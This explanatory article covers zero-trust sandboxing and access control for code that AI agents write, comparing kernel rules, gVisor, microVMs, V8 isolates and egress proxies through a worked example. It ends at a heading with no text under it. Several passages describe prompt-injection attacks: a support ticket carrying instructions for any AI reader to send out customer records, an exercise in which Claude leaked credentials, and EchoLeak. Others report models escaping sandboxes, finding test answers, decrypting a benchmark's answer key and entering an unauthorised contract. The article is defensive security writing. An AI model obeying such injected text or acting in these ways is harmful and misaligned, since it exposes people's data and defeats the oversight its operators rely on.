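# Zero-trust sandboxes for code written by AI agents, and how they work with access control on data queries

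## Why code written by an AI agent is treated as untrusted

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools and running code, often without a person approving each step. Organisations use agents to answer questions about their own data. An employee asks a question in plain language, and the agent writes a program, runs it and reports the result. The program may contain mistakes, and an outsider may have influenced the model that wrote it, so security engineers treat it much like a program from a stranger.

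Two controls limit the harm that untrusted code can do. A sandbox is an environment that restricts a program's access to files, the network, other processes and the host machine. Query-level access control applies rules that limit which tables, rows, columns and operations each data request may use. A gateway often enforces these rules. This service sits between the agent and a data source or tool, and it checks, changes, blocks or logs each request.

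Suppose a company has an `orders` table with 1,000 rows, 400 for US customers and 600 for EU customers. Ana, an analyst, may see only the US rows, with customers' email addresses masked. She asks an AI agent for refund rates. The agent writes a Python script to compute them and also reads a support ticket to look for the reasons behind the refunds. The ticket's sender hid instructions in it for any AI model that might read it, telling the model to collect the customer records and send them to an outside address. No one at the company has read the script or the ticket.

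### Why agents write code at all

A model conventionally uses a tool through a single fixed call. It outputs a short structured message, usually in JSON format, that names one function and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's context (the text the model works from). The model then selects the next call.

Making tool calls one at a time is clumsy for data analysis. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a manager who asks which of 20 team members overspent their quarterly travel budget. With single calls, the model makes 20 requests for expenses, receives 50 to 100 line items each time, and has to add up more than 2,000 items by reading them. With code, it writes one script that fetches the expenses, sums them per person, compares each total with the limit and prints the two or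 three names over it. Only those names return to the model. On complex research tasks, Anthropic found that using code this way cut average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text).

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced Python code as a general way for agents to act, and reported success rates up to 20 percentage points higher with up to 30% fewer actions. More recent results are broadly similar. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with JSON calls across 14 models on 309 tasks, and code did as well as JSON or better for 11 of the models. The other three were older GPT models that kept writing the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which crashed any script longer than one line. Code's advantage grew with the length of the job,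 reaching almost 19 points on chains of twelve or more calls. On tasks with several independent calls, code did worse on average, partly because of the same crashes. The functions were stand-ins that only recorded their arguments, so the scores measure whether a model requests the right calls and are weak evidence of whether its analysis would be correct.

In practice, the token savings from writing code may matter more than the gains in accuracy. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested three open models on tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside services. Having the models write code cut their token use by 84%, 70% and 90%. Success rose clearly for two models, but the third's small gain could be chance.

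When an agent can write code, engineers also don't have to guess what people will ask. Nobody at Ana's company has to build a function in advance for refund rates by product and by week. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) argues that one code environment replaces an unbounded number of narrow tools, but needs a sandboxed runtime. Single calls are better for quick lookups and for tasks where the model should look at every intermediate result, and Patel and colleagues still describe them as the dominant interface in deployed systems.

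Having an agent write code can also protect privacy. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a script copies customers' names, emails and phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a sales system without the data entering the model's context. As a result, someone who monitors only the model's conversation sees the script and its printed result but not the records being copied.

### Why nobody has reviewed the code

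A company's ordinary software goes through peer review and testing, and then the same version runs thousands of times. Ana's script answers one question. It runs seconds after the model writes it and may never run again, so there is no natural point for someone to review it.

One remedy is to ask the user for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, initially could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been harmless. But Anthropic also observed that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw, and the problem appeared within weeks of launch. Those users were mostly developers, who can read and judge a shell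 command, which an analyst like Ana may not be able to do.

A second model can do the reviewing instead. Anthropic built one for Claude Code that wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop. It is useful as one layer of protection, but because of those misses, Anthropic recommends running it inside a sandbox rather than in place of one.

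### Three sources of harm

Anthropic divides the risks by where the trouble starts: with the user, with the model or with an outside attacker.

A user may ask an agent to do something damaging out of malice, impatience with a check, or ignorance of what a command does. Ana might ask for "all customers, with emails" because she does not know the rule. Someone else can also trick a user into giving the agent harmful instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences inside the model rely on what the user appears to want, and here the instruction came from the user.

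Models also take actions that no one requested, even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer plain errors, but they are also better at finding ways to complete a task that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and renews it. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but no one authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

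The outside attacker's main tool is prompt injection, which is text that steers a model into following the attacker's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker writes the prompt, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, a database record or an email. Ana's support ticket is an example of the indirect form. Another example is the attack made possible by EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that came to light in mid-2025. A crafted email could make the assistant send out sensitive data without the recipient doing anything. The paper also describes attacks on data agents, in which injected text leads the model to write database queries that the user was never meant to run.

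Training has made models much harder to fool. On one public benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted between them. Anyone who can file support tickets for free can make many attempts.

Attackers can also get in through packages. A script that analyses data usually imports libraries written by strangers, and a malicious library runs with all the permissions of the script that loads it. An attacker can combine the two methods. OpenAI describes a coding agent sent to fix a bug in a repository whose files contain an instruction to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Anthropic notes that checking a package's source and pinning its version protects against malicious code but not malicious text. A connector can pass every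 malware scan and still deliver a document containing malicious text to the model.

Suppose Ana's script tries to copy the email column to an unknown server. She might have carelessly asked for that, the model might have added it as a helpful backup, or the ticket might have contained an instruction to do it. The Python code is the same each time, so the machine running it has no good way to tell the cases apart. A control that depends on guessing the motive will therefore miss some of them. Because a script cannot send what it does not have, keeping the credentials out of the sandbox works in all three cases.

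### What zero trust means

Security engineers called this approach zero trust long before AI agents. In this security model, no user, program or network location is trusted by default, and each access to a resource needs authorisation. It developed in opposition to the older perimeter model, in which a firewall guarded the company network and anyone inside could reach most of it. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was arguing against perimeters by 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

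*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account of zero trust. It defines the goal as accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. It also sets out seven tenets, which apply fairly directly to an agent run.

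| NIST's tenet | In Ana's case |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service counts as a resource | The `orders` table, the ticket system, the package index and the sandbox each need their own rules |
| Secure all communication, whatever its network location | A query from inside the company network meets the same checks as one from outside |
| Grant access per session, with the least privilege the task needs | Permission to read `orders` opens no other table and ends with the task |
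| Decide access by dynamic policy | The decision can weigh Ana's role, the agent's identity, the task and what the run has done so far |
| Monitor the integrity and security of all assets | The company checks and patches the sandbox's system image and libraries |
| Authenticate and authorise strictly before access, and keep re-evaluating | The company can withdraw access while the script is still running |
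| Collect information and use it to improve security | Logs tie each query and each refusal to Ana, the agent and the task |

The third tenet is looser than the definition because it applies to sessions, and Rose and colleagues allow that the check may have happened "sometime recently". A person using a sales dashboard makes a handful of requests in a session, but a script can make thousands, and the agent may have read a hostile ticket between the first request and the second. For agents, it is better to follow the stricter wording of the definition, which calls for a decision on each request.

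A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path applies that decision. Rose and colleagues split the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential for the session. When Ana's script sends a query, the gateway acts as the enforcement point. It holds the query and passes on who is asking, through which agent and for which table. The policy engine checks these details against the rules, and the gateway then allows, changes or refuses the query. A second enforcement point belongs at the sandbox's network exit, since a script that has received rows may try to send them elsewhere.

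The area behind each enforcement point is what NIST calls an implicit trust zone, where everything has the level of trust that the last check established. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed security and is treated as safe. A checkpoint cannot apply policy to what happens beyond it, so the zone behind it should be as small as possible. In Ana's case, a gateway in front of the whole data warehouse leaves a large zone, and one that checks each table leaves a smaller one. Code running beside the data, behind the last checkpoint, would be trusted without any further check.

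NIST SP 800-207 describes companies running vetted applications in sandboxes to protect them from a machine that may be infected. An agent's sandbox instead protects the machine from an unvetted program. Anyone who cites SP 800-207 as an endorsement of agent sandboxes is therefore relying on its general principles, not on its passage about sandboxes.

### What it adds to a sandbox

An ordinary sandbox applies the same restrictions to Ana's script as to the finance director's, even though the two people may be allowed to see different data. Zero trust ties each run to an identity. For agents, OpenAI recommends keeping the identities of the responsible user, the agent, the machine it runs on and the task distinct. The agent's software exchanges a token representing the task for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. It remains unsettled whether an agent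 should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and Anthropic suspects the answer will be a blend.

Zero trust also adds a decision about whether to allow each request. A typical sandbox only has settings, fixed when it starts, for which folders and network addresses the code can use. These settings can't let Ana's agent read `orders` for US customers but not for EU customers, because a sandbox controls access to files and connections, not individual rows.

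The third addition is the assumption that a breach has already happened. The designer supposes that an attacker controls the script and looks at what it could still do. OpenAI uses "effective blast radius" for the harm an agent could still cause with all controls in place, and "maximum completed effect" for the most serious thing it can finish before an independent decision intervenes. For a script that reads customer records, that effect may be a disclosure, which nobody can undo.

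Many products are labeled "zero trust" without doing any of this. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a longtime writer on the subject, recalls that around 2015 every vendor offered zero trust because it was a fad. Rose and colleagues had written that zero trust is "not a single architecture but a set of guiding principles", so no product can supply it alone. NIST's guidance is also voluntary. Its later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, describes example systems built with 24 collaborators and has no legal force. A container that starts with a fixed list of permitted websites and a database password shared by every user's agent may be a good sandbox. But calling it "zero trust" adds nothing, because every script in it has the same authority regardless of who made the request, and no one checks that authority again after the container starts.

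### Anthropic's framework for agents

In May 2026 Anthropic published a guide that applies these ideas to agents. The announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), summarizes the approach as trusting nothing, verifying everything and assuming that a breach has already occurred. The guide grades its controls in three tiers, which the announcement calls Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. However, accounts of the guide itself, including Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*, call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced.

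The Foundation tier is the minimum, and is enough by itself only for small teams. It requires cryptographic agent identities, since anyone can forge a plain label, along with short-lived tokens and roles that deny access by default. Permanent API keys no longer qualify, even at this tier. Most organisations should aim for the Enterprise tier, which adds rules based on context, such as the time or the sensitivity of the data. The Advanced tier, for regulated industries and national security, re-evaluates permission at every action and requires confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data even while a program is using it. In Pomerium's summary table, a separate sandbox for each agent first appears at the Enterprise tier. For Foundation, the table lists identity-based isolation, in which each service accepts connections only from callers named in its policy. That looks like a low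 minimum for agents that write their own code.

The announcement's central claim is that "Traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". The security newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and send email. Both permissions are correct, but an injected instruction can make the agent use them together to leak data. The guide recommends "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent can decide for itself as well as what it can reach. For instance, the agent could fill in the blanks in a prepared query instead of freely using the database language SQL. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons for letting agents write code, because free use of Python gives an agent close to the most agency possible.

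*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the guide a commercial with no named authors, no sources and a garbled history of the field, but grants that its security content is competent. The essay also considers one of the guide's design tests worth keeping, which is whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Tedium deters software less than it deters human attackers, although the essay notes that attackers who use AI still have to pay for tokens.

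In August 2026, OpenAI reached much the same position as the guide on legitimate permissions. It held that a policy that lets an agent analyse customer records is incomplete unless the runtime also limits where the data can go. Access rules still determine how much data can be misused. Ana's agent is allowed to read 400 rows of `orders`, and whoever wrote the ticket only needs to get the agent to use that permission for another purpose.

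## How a sandbox separates the code from the machine

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Arithmetic needs no system call, so a script whose system calls all fail can still waste processor time and memory, but it can do little else. A sandbox controls which system calls succeed and what software handles them.

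### One run from start to finish

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service for agents in enough detail to trace how it would run Ana's script. Before anything runs, the client software scans the script for the packages it imports, such as the data library pandas. A router then creates the environment by cloning a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with common packages already loaded.

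The new sandbox has no access to the host's files. It contains a read-only system image, with a private layer on top that holds any changes the script makes. If Ana's script needs a data file, someone has to supply it. Readie sends the data with the script, while other services mount a folder so that it appears inside the sandbox.

The script then starts, and the sandbox intercepts its system calls while it runs. The service also caps the script's resources; in the Readie experiments, each sandbox had 8 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A processor cap slows an endless loop without stopping it, so a service also needs a time limit after which it kills the run. When the script finishes, its result or error message goes back to the client, and the service destroys the sandbox and anything the script left in it.

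Developers may be tempted to skip that last step. *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* warns that when sandboxes start slowly, people reuse one for several tasks, which weakens its security. A file left behind by a malicious script could then affect the next user. But agents often run one script, look at the output and write another that needs the same variables, so Readie lets requests from the same session share a sandbox.

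### Rules in the host kernel

The lightest kind of boundary runs the script on the machine's kernel, which blocks certain actions. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the machine, and Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. Ordinary containers, such as Docker's, also share the machine's kernel.

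Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that uses bubblewrap and Seatbelt. Code inside it can change files only in the working folder and reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The same limits apply to every program the code starts. Anthropic argues that both the file and network limits are necessary. Without network limits, a script could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could alter files to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

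To escape, an attacker needs either a mistake in the rules or a bug in the host kernel that the permitted system calls can trigger. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, a Linux bug. A program opened a particular system file and used several threads to create a race condition in the kernel, which gave the attacker control of system memory. One such bug can be enough to escape this kind of sandbox, because the script shares a kernel with everything else on the machine.

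### Sandlock

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a sandbox of this kind that they built for agents on developers' own machines and released in May 2026. It needs no administrator rights, which developers often lack, and no container images.

Sandlock passes rules that are set before the script starts, such as which folders it may read, to Landlock and seccomp for the kernel to enforce. Other decisions depend on what the script does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. For those, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor, a small trusted program running outside the sandbox, decides whether to allow it. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation.

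In a well-known attack, one thread of a script asks to connect to a permitted address, and another thread overwrites that address in memory after the supervisor checks it but before the connection is made. Sandlock's supervisor guards against this by copying the address once, checking the copy, and using that same copy to make the connection itself.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages requires network access, but the analysis that follows may not, so a developer can have Sandlock remove that access once the packages are installed. Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different permissions and connect them by a pipe. In Ana's case, one stage could read the `orders` data with no network access, and another could contact an outside service with no access to the data. This separation doesn't restrict what passes through the pipe, so a hijacked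 first stage could still pass customer records to the second.

On a six-core workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the run time of a trivial command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 outside it, a difference within the noise. Inside Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. Network messages take longer when they pass through the supervisor. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters when a call to a remote service takes a tenth of a second or longer.

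The evidence on security is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or starting too many processes, and Sandlock enforced the policy in all ten. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but nobody in the evaluation tried to break out of the sandbox. The memory cap is also weaker than a container's, because Sandlock counts only the memory a script requests through certain system calls and misses some growth in memory use. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from their threat model, and they recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many customers.

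### A second kernel in ordinary software

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts another kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. When Ana's script asks to read a file, the Sentry answers, and a helper process gives it access to the files that belong to the container. The Sentry makes some system calls of its own to the host, but it never simply forwards the script's.

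An attacker therefore has to exploit a bug in the Sentry first, which only gives control of a program that is itself tightly sandboxed. According to gVisor, this sandbox's filter blocks the system calls that start another program or open a connection, with some exceptions depending on the configuration. The attacker then needs a second bug, in the host kernel, that the few remaining calls can trigger. A flaw like Dirty Cow is unlikely to exist in both kernels, because the Sentry's developers wrote theirs independently, in Go.

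gVisor leaves some protection to the host. The host kernel still has to cap memory and processor use. gVisor also offers little defence against hardware side channels, in which a program infers secret data from signals such as the timing of the processor.

All this interception slows the code down. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports that it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows sequential file reads by 20 to 40%. The paper calls this acceptable because its agents spend 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each answer from a model. The slower reads would matter more for a script that reads a very large data file.

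### A small virtual machine

A virtual machine goes further and gives the script its own complete guest kernel, running on partly simulated hardware. Traditional virtual machines took too long to start and used too many resources for a single script. Firecracker, which AWS uses, strips the simulated machine down to a "microVM", and Kata Containers wraps each container (or small group of them) in a lightweight virtual machine.

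An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the inside of the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker must also break the hypervisor, which enforces the separation, or the program that simulates the devices. Firecracker adds another barrier in case that program is compromised. In production, according to Firecracker, a "jailer" removes the program's privileges and confines it with the same sort of kernel rules that Sandlock uses.

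In June, AWS (2026) launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code from users or AI models. A developer supplies the application and instructions for building its environment. The service builds the environment once, starts the application and saves a snapshot, from which each new session begins. AWS says the service can suspend an idle microVM with its memory and disk intact, which suits an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model or a person. When the session ends, the service releases all of the microVM's resources.

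InfoQ (2026) calls a microVM a materially stronger boundary than a container. That seems right for ordinary containers, but it is less clear that a microVM is also stronger than gVisor. gVisor's developers point out that the code for simulating devices can be more complex than a system call and often runs without a sandbox. They have an interest in the comparison, but the point is fair, and Firecracker's jailer addresses part of it. The cloud companies use different methods. InfoQ lists gVisor at Google, microVMs on Microsoft's Hyper-V at Azure, Firecracker at AWS, and containers alongside a lighter method at Cloudflare.

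### Isolation inside a language runtime

Cloudflare's lighter method runs scripts in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, instead of giving each script its own operating system. V8 can hold many separate compartments, called isolates, in one process, and it prevents code in one isolate from reading the memory of another. Cloudflare accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact format into which developers can translate programs from other languages. V8 converts both into machine code, so customers never supply machine code directly.

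A script in an isolate can use only the functions that the surrounding software provides. Cloudflare's *Security model* explains that its platform has no function for opening local files, so a script cannot even request access to them. A container, by contrast, starts with all Linux system calls and then removes some.

An attacker needs a bug in V8, which is large and complicated. Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. An attacker who exploited one would be inside a process that may also hold other customers' code. As a second barrier, Cloudflare uses kernel rules to deny that process all access to the network and the filesystem. The company says it installs V8's security fixes within 24 hours. Cloudflare also separates customers it trusts less from those it trusts more.

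Sharing a process makes timing attacks a particular concern. Cloudflare therefore freezes the clock while code runs. A script that checks the time before and after a million steps gets the same time twice, so it cannot time its own work. An outside observer can still time the replies, though less precisely.

Isolates suit short scripts that call a few services better than they suit Ana's analysis. Cloudflare can run Python, but Varda and colleagues say that JavaScript loads and runs much faster there, and they suggest having the agent write JavaScript instead. Although a model can easily do that, switching is a bigger problem for an analyst whose company has years of work in pandas.

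### How much time isolation costs

| Sandbox | Start-up time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 6 ms | Running a trivial command from start to finish, from Wang and Zheng |
| V8 isolate | A few ms | Starting the isolate, from Varda and colleagues |
| Firecracker microVM | At most 125 ms | From the start command to the guest's first program, from Firecracker |
| gVisor container | About 320 ms, plus 3.1 ms per MB of preloaded packages | Restoring a snapshot, from Sivaraman and colleagues |

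These figures come from different machines, and the timing ends at different points, so they cannot be used to rank the four precisely. Memory use also differs. Firecracker's specification allows each microVM at most 5 MiB of overhead beyond the memory the guest uses, while an isolate needs only a few megabytes in total. Varda and colleagues say a typical container uses hundreds of megabytes.

For data analysis, most of the wait for a sandbox comes from loading packages. Sivaraman and colleagues built a container image with pandas and two other large libraries and started it on a machine that had no copy of the image. The sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the libraries. Even with everything on the local disk in compiled form, importing one of these libraries took 1 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot with the library already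 in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

An agent decides what it needs as it works, so nobody can prepare the perfect snapshot in advance. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first step. Readie keeps a few dozen snapshots and picks the one likely to be quickest for each script. Across 1,535 test scripts, it took 0.77 seconds on average, compared with about 17 seconds when the service installed the packages each time. On scripts from a separate source that it had not planned for, the average rose to 1.86 seconds.

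A company that chooses kernel rules over gVisor for speed may save a few tenths of a second on a script that spends several seconds loading its libraries. The saving matters more for a coding agent that runs dozens of tiny commands a minute, the kind of agent Sandlock is meant for.

### A reference design for Kubernetes

Many companies run their software on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a reference design for agents that help administer these clusters. In keeping with zero trust, the design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. One of its seven layers isolates the code that agents write and would also suit Ana's script.

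Podala Narasimha requires gVisor or Kata because he considers a standard container too weak for this job, since a single kernel bug is enough to escape it. The sample configuration gives each session one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of scratch space. The script runs without administrator rights on a read-only system image. The configuration identifies that image by its cryptographic fingerprint, so nobody can quietly substitute another. It also leaves out the access token that Kubernetes normally places in a container, which a script could otherwise use to send commands to the cluster.

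Each sandbox serves one session. To make this practical, the design keeps a pool of running sandboxes and assigns one to each new session.

How much work this takes depends on the cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service offers managed gVisor sandboxes that are ready in under a second, and Microsoft's offers Kata virtual machines. Amazon's had no managed equivalent as of October, although AWS had launched Lambda MicroVMs, a separate service, four months earlier. Its customers have to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves, and those who fall behind on patches lose much of the benefit.

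In one worked example, injected text leads an agent to write a script that looks for an access token and then attacks the kernel. The script finds no token, and gVisor or Kata separates it from the host kernel. The script could still escape, mainly through a bug in gVisor or Kata. The example is a reasoned argument, not an experiment. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped or time lost, and proposes tests for others to run.

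### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, and the choice depends largely on who is sitting at the keyboard.

In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last only for the session, and the code cannot access the user's computer. This protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another, but it also limits what Claude can do, since the code has no lasting workspace. A company that runs Ana's script on its own servers would have much the same protection and limits.

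Claude Code has to work on a developer's own files, so it runs on the developer's machine, inside a bubblewrap or Seatbelt sandbox. By default, commands in the sandbox can read files outside the working folder but cannot change them, and they have no network access. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so an injected instruction or a careless click can lead to a command running without the sandbox.

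Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the sandbox took effect and before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file on start-up. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading such files.

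Claude Cowork is for office workers, who cannot be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. It runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel. The code can reach only two folders on the computer's disk, the one the user selected and Claude's settings folder.

At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant an exception. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside, so that only the code it writes runs inside. Anthropic says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. It also moved local connectors outside, where they run like any other program the user has installed, so the virtual machine no longer limits what a malicious connector can do.

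Across the three products, Anthropic found that gVisor, seccomp, the hypervisors and other established parts held up, while the failures were in the newer software it had built around them.

### What the 93% and 84% figures measure

Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%. These figures measure only how often users approve prompts and how many they see, so they don't prove that approvals fail and sandboxes work.

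The 84% drop in prompts comes from use inside Anthropic. Most of the actions that had triggered prompts in Claude Code fell within limits that Anthropic could set in advance. Like the approval rate, the figure does not measure how many of the actions were harmful, and a sandbox with very loose rules would also produce few prompts.

Safety would also improve if people now read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, but Anthropic gives no approval rate for them. It found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, and also interrupt Claude more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they can recognise them.

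The better argument for the sandbox is that it limits any command run inside it, whether or not anyone is paying attention.

### What isolation hides, and what it leaves exposed

Companies often install endpoint security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs, files and connections. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confines the code also blocks the security software, which detects only a single process and cannot inspect what happens within it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but these can reveal a leak only after it has happened, and Anthropic acknowledges that they cannot replace live monitoring.

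The Kubernetes design may have the same problem. It relies on a monitor called Tetragon to kill any script that tries to open an access token. Tetragon works from the host's kernel, while gVisor and Kata keep the script's own system calls away from that kernel. Unless the monitor also runs inside the sandbox, it may miss the attempt. A company that uses both protections should test them together.

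Isolation also doesn't protect files that someone deliberately puts inside the sandbox. Claude Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to work out where the shortcut leads before it checks the path. As another safeguard, Sandlock can hold a script's changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them.

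These measures protect files from damage, but the script can still read everything in them. Suppose a colleague exports the full `orders` table to a spreadsheet and mounts it, read-only, for Ana's agent. The script can then read all 1,000 rows with every email address unmasked, including the 600 EU rows that Ana is not allowed to see.

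## What the code can reach: network, credentials and approved services

A script that has read all 1,000 rows of an exported spreadsheet can do little harm outside the company unless it can send them somewhere. Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. An agent's code usually needs some egress, for example to install a library, query the data warehouse or fetch support tickets. Any of those connections could also carry data out, and many of them require a password or key that a hostile script might steal.

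### Refusing connections by default

The safest starting point is to block every outgoing connection except those to an allowlist, a list of the few destinations the task needs. Blocking only known bad addresses works poorly because an attacker can register a new one in minutes.

In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design, the agent can contact only the cluster's name-lookup service, the gateway and the model. The sandboxes that run its code usually have no outside connection. If a task needs one, a person must approve it, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it. The rules identify hosts by name because outside services often change their IP addresses. Kubernetes' standard network rules work only with IP addresses, so the design needs an add-on that can filter by name.

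A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. It can enforce an allowlist only if the script has no other route to the network. Administrators often point programs to a proxy through environment variables, which are named settings that a program can read when it starts. But programs can ignore these variables, and a malicious script would. Anthropic's deployment guide notes that one of JavaScript's standard functions for web requests ignores them by default.

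The guide therefore suggests giving the container no network and connecting it to a proxy on the host through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Name lookups and direct connections to other hosts then fail inside the container. A virtual machine can use the same setup, with no network interface and a single channel to the host.

Products differ in how much network access they allow by default. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps the network off for commands on a user's own machine until the user turns it on, and GitHub puts its cloud coding agent behind a firewall. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels of network access for Claude Code's cloud sessions: none, a "Trusted" list, a custom list, and any domain. The default is Trusted, which allows access to package registries, GitHub and the cloud providers' software kits.

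Other defaults are looser. Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents. It found that the network controls worked, but sessions had unrestricted internet access until the customer changed a setting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default on a developer's own machine. If someone turns it on and it fails to start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless an administrator has configured it to exit instead.

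### One request through the proxy

Suppose Ana's script requests every ticket tagged "refund" from `tickets.example.com`, where an outside vendor stores the tickets. The steps below combine features that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their own agents.

The proxy first checks the destination against the allowlist. Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, and a simple proxy passes the encrypted data along without reading it, so it has to rely on the host name that the script supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this and reach hosts that are not on the list.

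A stricter proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. Programs in the sandbox will normally reject the proxy because it isn't the destination they requested, so an administrator has to install its certificate in the sandbox first. Managing certificates adds work, and the proxy is an attractive target for attackers because it can read every record and password that passes through it.

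The proxy then checks which run the request belongs to. In Claude Managed Agents, a call to an outside tool carries a token tied to the session. If the company has recorded that the session belongs to Ana's refund task, the proxy can apply the rules for that task. The same identity can later determine which rows a query returns.

The proxy can then check the content of the request. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits requests by HTTP method, the word at the start of a web request that indicates its purpose. `GET` retrieves data, and `POST` usually submits it. Ana's task only involves reading tickets, so the proxy can refuse every method except `GET`.

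This check could decide whether the attack succeeds. The attacker is a customer who filed one of the tickets, so if the script could post a reply, the ticket system might email it to that customer with the stolen rows in it. But limiting the method is a crude check, because a `GET` request can carry some data in its URL, and many services use `POST` for harmless searches. A better rule also limits which pages the script may request and with what parameters.

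The request reaches the proxy without a key for the ticket system. The proxy takes the key from a store outside the sandbox, adds it and forwards the request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* calls a component that does this a credential broker. The proxy then returns the tickets to the script without the key.

Finally, the proxy logs the request and its decision. According to OpenAI, Codex can export the proxy's decisions together with the user's prompts, the approvals and tool call results. Those extra records help an investigator work out why a connection happened. They are less useful for spotting a leak through a permitted route because, as Anthropic points out, if injected text makes an agent send data that way, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

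### Why a secret outside the sandbox cannot leak from it

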